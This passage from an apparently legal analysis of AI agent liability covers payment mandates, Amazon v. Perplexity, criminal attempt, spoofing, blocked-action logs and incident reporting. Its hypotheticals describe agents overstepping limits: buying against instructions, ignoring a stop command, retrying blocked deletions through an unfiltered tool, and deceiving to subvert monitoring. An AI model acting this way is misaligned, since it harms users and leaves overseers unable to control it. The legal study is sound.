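The user gives approval on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a payment app. The protocol treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so it does not allow an AI model to run this screen.

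AP2's *Flow Examples* describes what happens when the user is present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed description of the purchase.
2. The agent drafts the closed Checkout and Payment Mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The user reviews the purchase there and approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates with the user's digital key.
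4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token, a temporary substitute for the card details.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to the same purchase.
6. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a code computed from the merchant's description of the purchase. If someone changes the description afterwards, the code no longer matches.

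The order is different when the user will be away:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with the user's conditions. She approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them with her key. They also identify the agent's own key, so that no other program can use them.
2. The user leaves, and the agent looks for a purchase that meets the conditions.
3. When it finds one, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key.
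4. The credential provider and the merchant each receive the open and closed mandates that concern them, and must refuse the purchase if it does not meet the conditions.
5. If the checks succeed, the payment goes ahead and the agent receives the same receipts as before.

If the user had signed open mandates for size 42 and a maximum of $200, the merchant should have refused the order for size 40 and the credential provider should have refused to pay $250, which would have blocked both purchases.

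This works only if the mandates contain the right conditions. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must tell the user what it understands she wants it to buy, and she must confirm this. If the agent leaves out the size and she does not notice, size 40 will pass every check. A merchant that is unsure what she wants can ask her to return and approve the final purchase. But if she then approves a screen that shows size 40, the record will be strong evidence against her.

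In one version of the system, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user consents, rather than the user signing with hers. This makes the record less convincing if the two disagree about what she approved.

### What the records leave open

The AP2 specification explains how to check mandates and receipts in a dispute, but it puts the handling of disputes outside its scope. According to the documentation, AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence that helps them establish rules on liability. The networks, courts and legislatures still have to decide who pays.

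In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, which it can do because the user approved its access weeks earlier and the shop still accepts that approval. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, those of the agent's provider show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. Luitel criticises the lack of anything connecting the charge to the task, even though each record may be accurate.

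A merchant that followed AP2 should refuse the shirt order, since the user never signed a mandate for it. The problem in this example is therefore greater for purchases made without mandates. But Luitel's broader criticism also applies to AP2. If the records prove that the user set a limit of $200 and the credential provider wrongly approved $250, the protocol still does not require the provider to compensate her.

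The two American regulations might also treat the shirt example differently. Under Regulation E, the exception depends on whether the user gave the agent access to her account, so it could apply even though she forbade any purchase. Regulation Z's comment on relatives and coworkers covers people whom the cardholder has allowed to make purchases. A credit card user could argue that it does not apply to an agent she allowed only to search, although the issuer might still rely on apparent authority.

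Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users under documented, limited and revocable authority to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the final purchase across different companies.

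### What banks and card networks have done

Card networks have their own dispute rules, which can give cardholders more protection than the law requires. Much of the networks' shared work on software agents so far concerns evidence. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group that is developing standards for agent payments, building on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how companies present and check that consent as evidence. These standards should help a bank establish whether a purchase stayed within the user's limits, but they do not require a refund if it exceeded them.

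In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks otherwise hold the customer who authorised the AI responsible for such purchases.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American banks, held a symposium on agent payments in late 2025. Its report, *Agentic AI Payments*, includes a chapter on what current rules cover and where they leave gaps.

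Others disagree about who should bear the loss. PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026) reports that the payments company FIS argued at a US House of Representatives hearing on 2 December 2026 for applying the existing rules of whichever payment system the agent used. This would be simple for banks, but existing American rules would probably leave the user to pay for the $250 shoes.

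At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The case for this is good when the instruction is as clear as a $200 limit, because the provider can see the instruction and improve the software, but weaker when the user was vague. Making providers bear the losses would also require a change in the law or in their contracts, since Regulations E and Z deal with the customer's liability to the bank or card issuer. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers' terms often disclaim responsibility for purchases, though courts might not enforce a disclaimer that puts all of the risk on the user.

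For now, an American user whose agent overspends should promptly tell her bank or card issuer that the agent may no longer use her account. This will probably not recover the $250, but it should make any later purchases by the agent unauthorised.

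## Who is acting when an agent uses another company's website?

Many software agents shop and pay through websites that companies built for people. The user has usually allowed the agent to use her account, but the company may not want agents on its site. Under computer-access law, the agent may need the company's permission as well as the user's, and entering a computer system without permission can be a crime.

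In the United States, the main statute is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1984. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. Protected computers include any used in interstate commerce, so the act covers practically every web server. A victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue. California has a similar law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

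On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to a software agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon had sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon for users. The opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), depends heavily on whose computer communicated with Amazon's.

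### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the process works roughly like this:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
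2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The Assistant follows the instructions in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore work out what to do next, but the user's computer does it. They never contact Amazon's servers directly.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of pages that require a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). A browser can identify itself through its "user-agent string", a short label it sends to websites. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this label, which made the Assistant harder for Amazon to block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the label after Amazon first blocked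 the Assistant.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued in November 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while the case is pending. To get it, Amazon had to show, among other things, that it would probably win.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon had spent well over $5,000 in response, including on employees' work to detect and block Comet. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data its agent had collected there. The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on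 Amazon for Now* (2026).

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it ran a promotion that caused messages to go to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, but Power Ventures carried on. The court held it liable under the CFAA because it needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this ruling, a website's owner can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

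Amazon's case looked much the same. Its customers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. It told Perplexity again after the release.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser. Safari can fill in a shopper's address and card details, but no one thinks that Apple has visited the shop's website. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages and fills in forms, while the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers. In Amazon's view, those directions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own.

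The three judges agreed with Perplexity and vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Judge Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool and not a person, so it could not be the one accessing Amazon.

The Ninth Circuit then considered whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. The Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself amount to entry; the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

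The judges therefore did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. They distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute against liability. The rule matters even though this is a civil case, because the CFAA's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be guilty of conspiring with it or aiding it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

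The route the messages take cannot fully explain the result. If a hacker secretly takes control of an employee's computer and uses it to open files on the employer's server, the hacker has surely accessed the server, even though only the employee's computer contacted it. The Assistant differs mainly because the user asked for its help. Her request therefore seems at least as important as the software's location, but the court does not say how much weight each should carry.

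The court gave even less reasoning on California's statute, which also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Amazon could argue that Perplexity's instructions cause the user's browser to contact Amazon. The court said only that the statute still focuses on whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was the user.

### What the ruling does not decide

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that does amount to accessing Amazon's servers, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. *Power Ventures* remains good law for a company that does access someone else's site.

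Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. For example, it could close the account of a customer who uses the Assistant, just as the cartridge seller could close the account of a company that sends automated orders against its rules. Zefang Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that nothing in the court record suggests Amazon has done this. Amazon would lose paying customers if it closed their accounts, which may explain why it sued Perplexity instead.

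If the user is the one accessing Amazon, her risk under the CFAA looks small as long as she uses her own valid login, though Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns in its headline that she might be breaking the law. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant searched a database that he was entitled to use, but for a purpose his department prohibited. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A shopper who breaks a website's rule about software has a similar defence, though she may still be in breach of contract.

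### An agent that runs on the provider's servers

Some agents, such as ChatGPT's, work on their own virtual computer instead of the customer's. Suppose Perplexity moved the Assistant to its own servers, where a browser logged in to Amazon with the user's password. The user would make the same request and the agent would click the same buttons, but Perplexity's machines would now contact Amazon's directly.

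Perplexity's position would then be much weaker, because it would have lost the main fact in its favour. Since "whoever" includes companies, a court could easily find that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon. Under *Power Ventures*, Perplexity would need Amazon's permission, which Amazon has refused. Perplexity could still argue that the user was acting through a tool located elsewhere, and the rule of lenity would give that argument some support.

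Wu objects to making so much depend on where the software runs, which an ordinary user cannot be expected to know and which has little to do with hacking. He proposes a "presumption of authorization", under which a provider whose agent is carrying out a user's task has the same permission to enter the site as the user. The site's owner could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes. For example, Perplexity would lose the protection if it used customers' logins to collect Amazon's prices for a separate business.

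Wu's proposal draws on agency law and on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini, a software support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who were entitled to them. Oracle's terms prohibited this method, but the Ninth Circuit held that taking data by a prohibited method did not violate California's statute if the taking itself was generally permitted.

The presumption would treat identical shopping trips alike, which is an advantage over a test based on whose server sends the request. But it is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, which allowed Facebook to revoke a company's access despite the users' consent. It also requires the site's owner to prove what the provider did with the visit, even though the owner cannot see the user's instructions. Wu replies that the owner can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain other evidence during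 a lawsuit. This helps less if the agent has disguised itself as a person, because the owner may not know which visits to examine.

Wu does not think a disguise should defeat the presumption, because Amazon blocked the customer's choice of software while her login remained valid. He would leave such disputes to contract law and other private claims. But Amazon's contract is with its customers, so if Perplexity has not agreed to the terms itself, Amazon may need some other claim to stop it.

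### An agent that ignores an instruction to stop

Suppose the Assistant runs on the user's computer, as it does today, but keeps opening pages in her Amazon account after she has told it to stop. It is hard to say that she is still accessing Amazon with its help, because the CFAA requires intentional access and she wants the access to stop.

Perplexity is the obvious alternative, because its servers are still sending instructions and the user is no longer directing the Assistant. This could be the kind of control that the Ninth Circuit left open. However, Perplexity must also have acted intentionally. If it designed the Assistant to ignore such instructions, or learned of the problem and let it continue, Amazon would have a plausible claim. If a bug caused the problem and nobody at Perplexity knew, perhaps no one has violated the CFAA, even though neither the user nor Amazon permitted the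 visits. Any remedy would then have to come from contract or tort law.

The American law professor Orin Kerr proposed a useful test for shared passwords, which he discusses in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published before the ruling. Under this test, someone who borrows an account holder's password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr gives the example of an employee whose boss lent him a house key to feed the pets. A court held that the employee trespassed when he later used the key for another purpose. Under Kerr's test, Perplexity would lose the user's authorisation when she tells the Assistant to stop.

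The result under Wu's presumption is less certain. He says a provider loses protection when it goes beyond what the user's "immediate command" requires, which would cover an agent that will not stop. But he would also require the site's owner to show that the visit served the provider's own ends, and a malfunctioning agent may not serve anyone's. The first test suits this case better, since the user's permission has ended whether or not Perplexity gains from the extra visits.

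### Reactions and Amazon's new complaint

The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as technically and legally correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also welcomed the ruling but noted that the court had not overturned *Power Ventures*.

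Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, was more doubtful. He expects courts to examine exactly how much each provider does for its users, and thinks a provider that crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" will become the legally responsible actor. This could lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits. Goldman is also torn over whether the law should enforce websites' restrictions. Enforcing all of them would put people at risk of liability for ordinary browsing, but Amazon had made its wishes clear, and he asks why the law should not support them.

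On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). It also argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard to Chesney's decision, and that their ruling could dominate an area with few other cases (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

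Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about its servers. This could matter a great deal because the judges relied on the premise that Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. If Amazon proves otherwise, the case will look more like the version in which the agent runs on the provider's servers.

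The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Wu points out that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which buys from other retailers' websites.

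Amazon may since have had more success in court. On 3 December 2026, *Bloomberg Law*, a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC, quoted a news report about an "Amazon ruling" that allowed anti-hacking claims. The notice does not name the court or the defendant, but the ruling probably concerns the new complaint against Perplexity. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, called the decision "dangerous", arguing that Congress did not write the CFAA to criminalise customers who use a different tool to do what they are already allowed to do. A decision to let a claim proceed normally means only that the alleged conduct, if proven, could break the law, so Amazon would still have to prove what Perplexity's servers did.

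## Can a blocked or unfinished action have legal consequences?

In ending (a), a spending filter blocks the draft order for 1,000 cartridges. The seller never receives an offer, so there is no contract and the company owes it nothing. The seller cannot sue for negligence either, because negligence requires actual damage and the seller has lost nothing. The result is the same even if the seller later hears about the draft and would gladly have filled the order.

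However, the filter stopped only the order. If the agent first logged in to the seller's portal to check prices, that visit was an executed action, and computer-access law applies to it as usual. The company may also run out of ink, because the filter blocked the 100 cartridges it needed along with the 900 extra ones. Whether it can recover that loss depends mainly on its contract with the provider.

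### Criminal attempt

Criminal law is the best-known exception to this default, because it punishes some failed attempts to commit crimes. Many American states base their rules on the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under section 5.01, a person is guilty of an attempt if he acts with the purpose of committing a crime and takes a "substantial step" towards it that strongly corroborates that purpose.

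The code has no legal force of its own, but the Hawaii State Legislature enacted a version of it as *Part I. Criminal Attempt*. To be guilty of attempt in Hawaii, a person must intentionally take a substantial step in a course of conduct "intended to culminate" in the crime. If the crime consists of causing a particular result, such as damage to a computer, knowing that the conduct will cause that result can also be enough. English law also requires intent, but it describes the necessary conduct as an act that is "more than merely preparatory".

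Suppose the purchasing agent finds a leaked password for a supplier's internal price database. It tries to log in to find the lowest price the supplier will accept, and a filter on the company's own network blocks the request. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes attempts as well as completed access, and federal courts generally judge attempts by a test much like the Model Penal Code's.

If a manager told the agent to use the password, she could be guilty of attempt even though the supplier's database was never in danger. She wanted the unauthorised access, and giving the agent the password with that instruction is probably a substantial step. The filter is no defence under the code, which judges her conduct by the circumstances as she believed them to be. She also cannot claim to have abandoned the plan, because that defence requires a voluntary change of mind.

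If she asked only for the cheapest cartridges, she lacked the necessary purpose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines a similar problem, mainly under UK law. In its example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. On a traditional analysis, the user is not liable because she did not intend a crime, and the developer is not liable because it did not foresee one. The agent cannot be liable because it is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind.

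Krook discusses completed crimes, but the gap is wider for attempts, because an attempt generally requires intent, while many completed crimes require only recklessness or negligence. A reckless driver who kills someone may be guilty of manslaughter. If he narrowly misses, he is not guilty of attempted manslaughter, though he may have committed a separate endangerment offence. Similarly, a manager who carelessly gives an agent too much freedom does not attempt the crimes that a filter later prevents.

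*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that when an AI system makes its own choices, the people behind it may have too little causal connection to the act, and too little knowledge of it, to have the required state of mind. Prosecutors may then focus on the human closest to the act. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. That approach makes little sense for a blocked action, because the closest human may be the person who stopped it.

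An agent may attempt a more serious crime than the one its user intended. Krook, citing a 1985 case, suggests that the user could be responsible for the more serious crime if it is of the same kind and she foresaw it as possible. But the UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and English courts now treat foresight only as evidence of intent.

Krook proposes two new offences to close some of these gaps, though neither is law. One would impose strict liability, which does not require intent, on users who take risks that are common knowledge. The other would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. A user might commit this second offence by defeating one safeguard, even if another then prevented any further crime.

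### Spoofing

American commodities law goes further than the law of attempt and makes one kind of unfinished transaction a crime in itself. Traders use "execution" more narrowly than software engineers do. An order that has reached a futures exchange has already taken effect outside the trader's systems, because other people can see it and respond to it, but traders call it executed only when somebody trades on it.

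In 2010 Congress amended the Commodity Exchange Act to forbid spoofing, which the act defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), the intent to cancel is enough to establish spoofing. Prosecutors do not have to meet the older, stricter requirements for market manipulation.

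The leading case concerns Michael Coscia, who commissioned two programs to trade futures for him in 2011. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper:

1. Coscia's software offered to sell five contracts at 32,755 (in the exchange's price units), which was above the market price.
2. It placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. These made demand seem to be rising, and the five contracts sold at 32,755.
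3. It then offered to buy five contracts at 32,750 and placed orders to sell 184 contracts, first at 32,770 and then at 32,765. The apparent glut pushed the price down, and Coscia bought his five contracts at 32,750.
4. It immediately cancelled the large orders.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, Coscia's software repeated this pattern tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making him $1.4 million.

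Coscia's defence was that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded on them. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that nothing distinguished his intent from theirs. The evidence at his trial suggested otherwise:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
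| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size relative to average trade | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as either the small order filled completely or a large one began to fill.

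A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in 2017. Ripple explained that legality depends on the trader's intent when placing the order. A "fill-or-kill" order, which the exchange cancels unless it can fill the whole order immediately, is legal because the trader wants it filled, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders filled. In 2025 the same court held in *United States v. Smith*, a case about three former JPMorgan traders, that spoofing also counts as fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

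Coscia's intent was fairly easy to prove because he had told a programmer what he wanted and the programmer testified. Suppose instead that a firm tells a trading agent only to make money, and the agent discovers by trial and error that placing and cancelling large orders moves prices. Perhaps nobody at the firm intended to cancel anything, but if managers notice the pattern and leave the agent running, prosecutors could argue that they intended the later cancellations. The majority in *Quoine* reasoned similarly about people who knowingly leave a program running, but *Quoine* is a Singaporean contract case, so it offers only an analogy for an American spoofing charge.

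The ban covers trading on registered exchanges, so it does not apply to an ordinary purchasing agent. The cartridge company's agent would not break this law if it sent orders to five suppliers and cancelled four once it knew which supplier could deliver first. But a company that sent orders it never meant to honour, to trick suppliers into cutting their prices, might be liable for fraud under the general law.

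### What a log of blocked actions can prove

A blocked action can also matter later, after a different action has caused harm. Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its customer database. Over two months, a filter blocks 14 attempts to delete records that customers still need. The agent then tries again with a tool the filter does not cover, and one customer permanently loses its files.

The customer can now show damage, so it can sue for negligence. The log of blocked attempts is strong evidence that the company should have foreseen the deletion, which will be one issue in the case. American courts commonly admit evidence of similar earlier incidents to show that a defendant knew of a danger, for example when several people have fallen on the same staircase. Applying this well-established rule to software actions that a filter stopped is an argument by analogy, though a close one, because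 the earlier attempts show the same fault in the same agent.

The company could use the log to argue that the filter had worked 14 times in a row, so relying on it was reasonable. The customer would answer that an agent which keeps trying to delete live records will eventually succeed. Much would depend on what the company did after the first few blocks. If an engineer investigated and restricted the agent's other tools, the log would show that the company was careful but missed something, whereas if nobody acted, it would show that the company relied on a single filter to contain a known problem.

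The company might also say that nobody had read the log. This is a weak answer to a negligence claim, which usually depends on what the company should have known as well as what it knew. The answer is stronger if the 14 entries were buried among thousands of harmless ones. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that automated monitoring can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a considerable burden. They also cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a short log does not prove that an agent behaved well.

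Blocked actions could matter in contract law too. Suppose the spending filter had already stopped several orders for 1,000 cartridges and the agent then sent one by email. In a state that had enacted article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, the company could hardly rely on the article's defence for unexpected actions.

In a lawsuit, the company would probably have to hand over the log. Under rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side can obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence, if the request is proportionate. The rule has no exemption for records of actions that never took effect. Once the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, rule 37(e) allows the judge to tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. The company may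 usually delete old logs on a routine schedule before any dispute is in sight.

Courts can extend these duties to AI providers. Krook cites the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, in which a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The European Union's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems, can also order their operators to keep any data needed to check compliance, even before anyone has suffered harm. It gained this power when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026.

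### When somebody has to report it

A company may have to tell the authorities about a failure even if nobody sues. Most of the new laws on AI require a report only once harm has occurred. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a "serious incident", which the act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

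- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Once the provider or the system's user learns of the incident, the provider normally has up to 15 days to report it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure.

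According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the act contains no duty to report incidents that are not serious. The AI system must also have caused the harm, or be likely to have caused it, and a blocked action has caused none. The two-day deadline also covers "widespread infringements", but under the draft only those that are also serious incidents. This limit excludes some near misses that the definition might otherwise cover, since the term includes conduct merely "likely to harm" people in several countries.

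The duty has little practical effect so far. Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A program that orders office supplies would probably not be high-risk under either set of rules.

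The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity can require a company to report an incident before its services fail. The directive, which applies through national law to companies in critical sectors, covers incidents that have caused severe operational disruption or are "capable of causing" it. But the event must already have compromised the company's data or systems in some way, so an attempt that a filter stopped completely would not normally qualify.

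California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues explain, most of the definition involves death, injury or other harm, but one part covers deception without requiring harm. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The wording arguably covers failed deception, so this may be the clearest case of an AI law requiring a company to report a blocked action. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same definition.

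Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), American aviation databases record them alongside accidents because near misses expose weaknesses before anyone is hurt. One of these databases belongs to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and crew members, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026). A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report what happened so that other pilots can learn from it.

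AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, accepts "near harm" events, but it relies heavily on news coverage and public submissions, which will rarely include an action that a company's own filter stopped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades arrangements for governing AI, has separate criteria for whether reporting covers near misses and whether it is compulsory.

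### Would penalties discourage logging?

One argument against attaching legal consequences to blocked actions is that companies would stop recording them. If a log can only hurt a company in court, its lawyers may advise it to set its filter to block deletions without logging them. The company might even remove the filter's more sensitive rules, since each block would create another piece of evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that in aviation, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions, and that without this separation operators tend to suppress incident reports. The paper also discusses a proposal to improve the EU's reporting system by separating reports from liability.

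One argument for reporting blocked actions is that they reveal the same faults as harmful actions, before anyone is harmed. Dixon and Frase, two researchers at Georgetown University, therefore favour compulsory reporting of near misses as well as all actual incidents. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main difficulty, which is that more reports mean more work for companies and for the authorities that have to read them. Software agents could generate an enormous number of reports, because a filter may block harmless actions all day. A duty to report every block would probably make the important warnings hard to find.

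Under American regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration cannot use a pilot's report to NASA in an enforcement action against the pilot, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The agency can still act on what it learns from other sources. A legislature could adopt a similar compromise for AI by promising not to fine companies on the basis of their reports about blocked actions, while leaving the underlying logs available to a customer who later suffers harm. No general rule of this kind exists for AI, and even with one, a company that worries more about lawsuits than fines might not report them.

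In American law, rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is also meant to avoid discouraging safety improvements. It bars an injured person from using repairs the defendant made after the injury as evidence of negligence. The rule does not protect a company that tightens its filter after a near miss, because the improvement comes before the injury. Its reasoning would support extending it to such improvements, but a court could not simply read that extension into the present text.

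The fear that keeping records will create evidence is also somewhat exaggerated where the law considers what a company should have known. If a company runs an agent with access to customers' files and keeps no record of the actions its filter blocks, that alone may make it look careless. The company also loses the chance to show that it noticed the problem and responded.

It seems fairest to let courts consider how a company responded to a block if harm later follows, but not to penalise it for the block itself. After ending (a), the cartridge company should find out why the agent multiplied the order by ten and check whether the agent could have sent the same order by email. If the company does neither and an oversized order later gets through, the record of the first one will weaken its case.

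## Who pays when an agent's action harms someone, and does human approval change that?

Once a software agent has harmed someone, the victim can sue the user, the provider or both. The usual claim is negligence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI, lists what the victim has to prove under that state's law:

- The defendant owed the victim a duty of care.
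- The defendant breached that duty.
- The breach caused the injury, and the connection was close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.
- The victim suffered damage.

In the analysis's hypothetical, a company skips safety tests to save money and sells navigation software for self-driving cars. When one car reaches an unmarked road closure, the software accelerates instead of stopping, and the car injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has a good claim against the company.

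Suppose instead that the software only gives directions, and a driver follows them into the closed road and hits the pedestrian. The company has been just as careless, but the driver also owed the pedestrian a duty to watch the road. A court would probably divide responsibility between the company and the driver. When the software does the driving, there may be no careless driver, so more of the blame falls on whoever built or deployed the system.

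The company escapes liability completely only if the driver's conduct was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent of the company's carelessness that the company is no longer legally responsible. Using the directions to run somebody over on purpose would probably qualify, but trusting them too much probably would not, because a maker of navigation software should expect drivers to do that. When a person acts between the software and the harm, then, that person often becomes a defendant alongside the company.

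### Is advice a product?

Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can often recover damages from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, such a claim can depend heavily on whether the system recommends actions or executes them.

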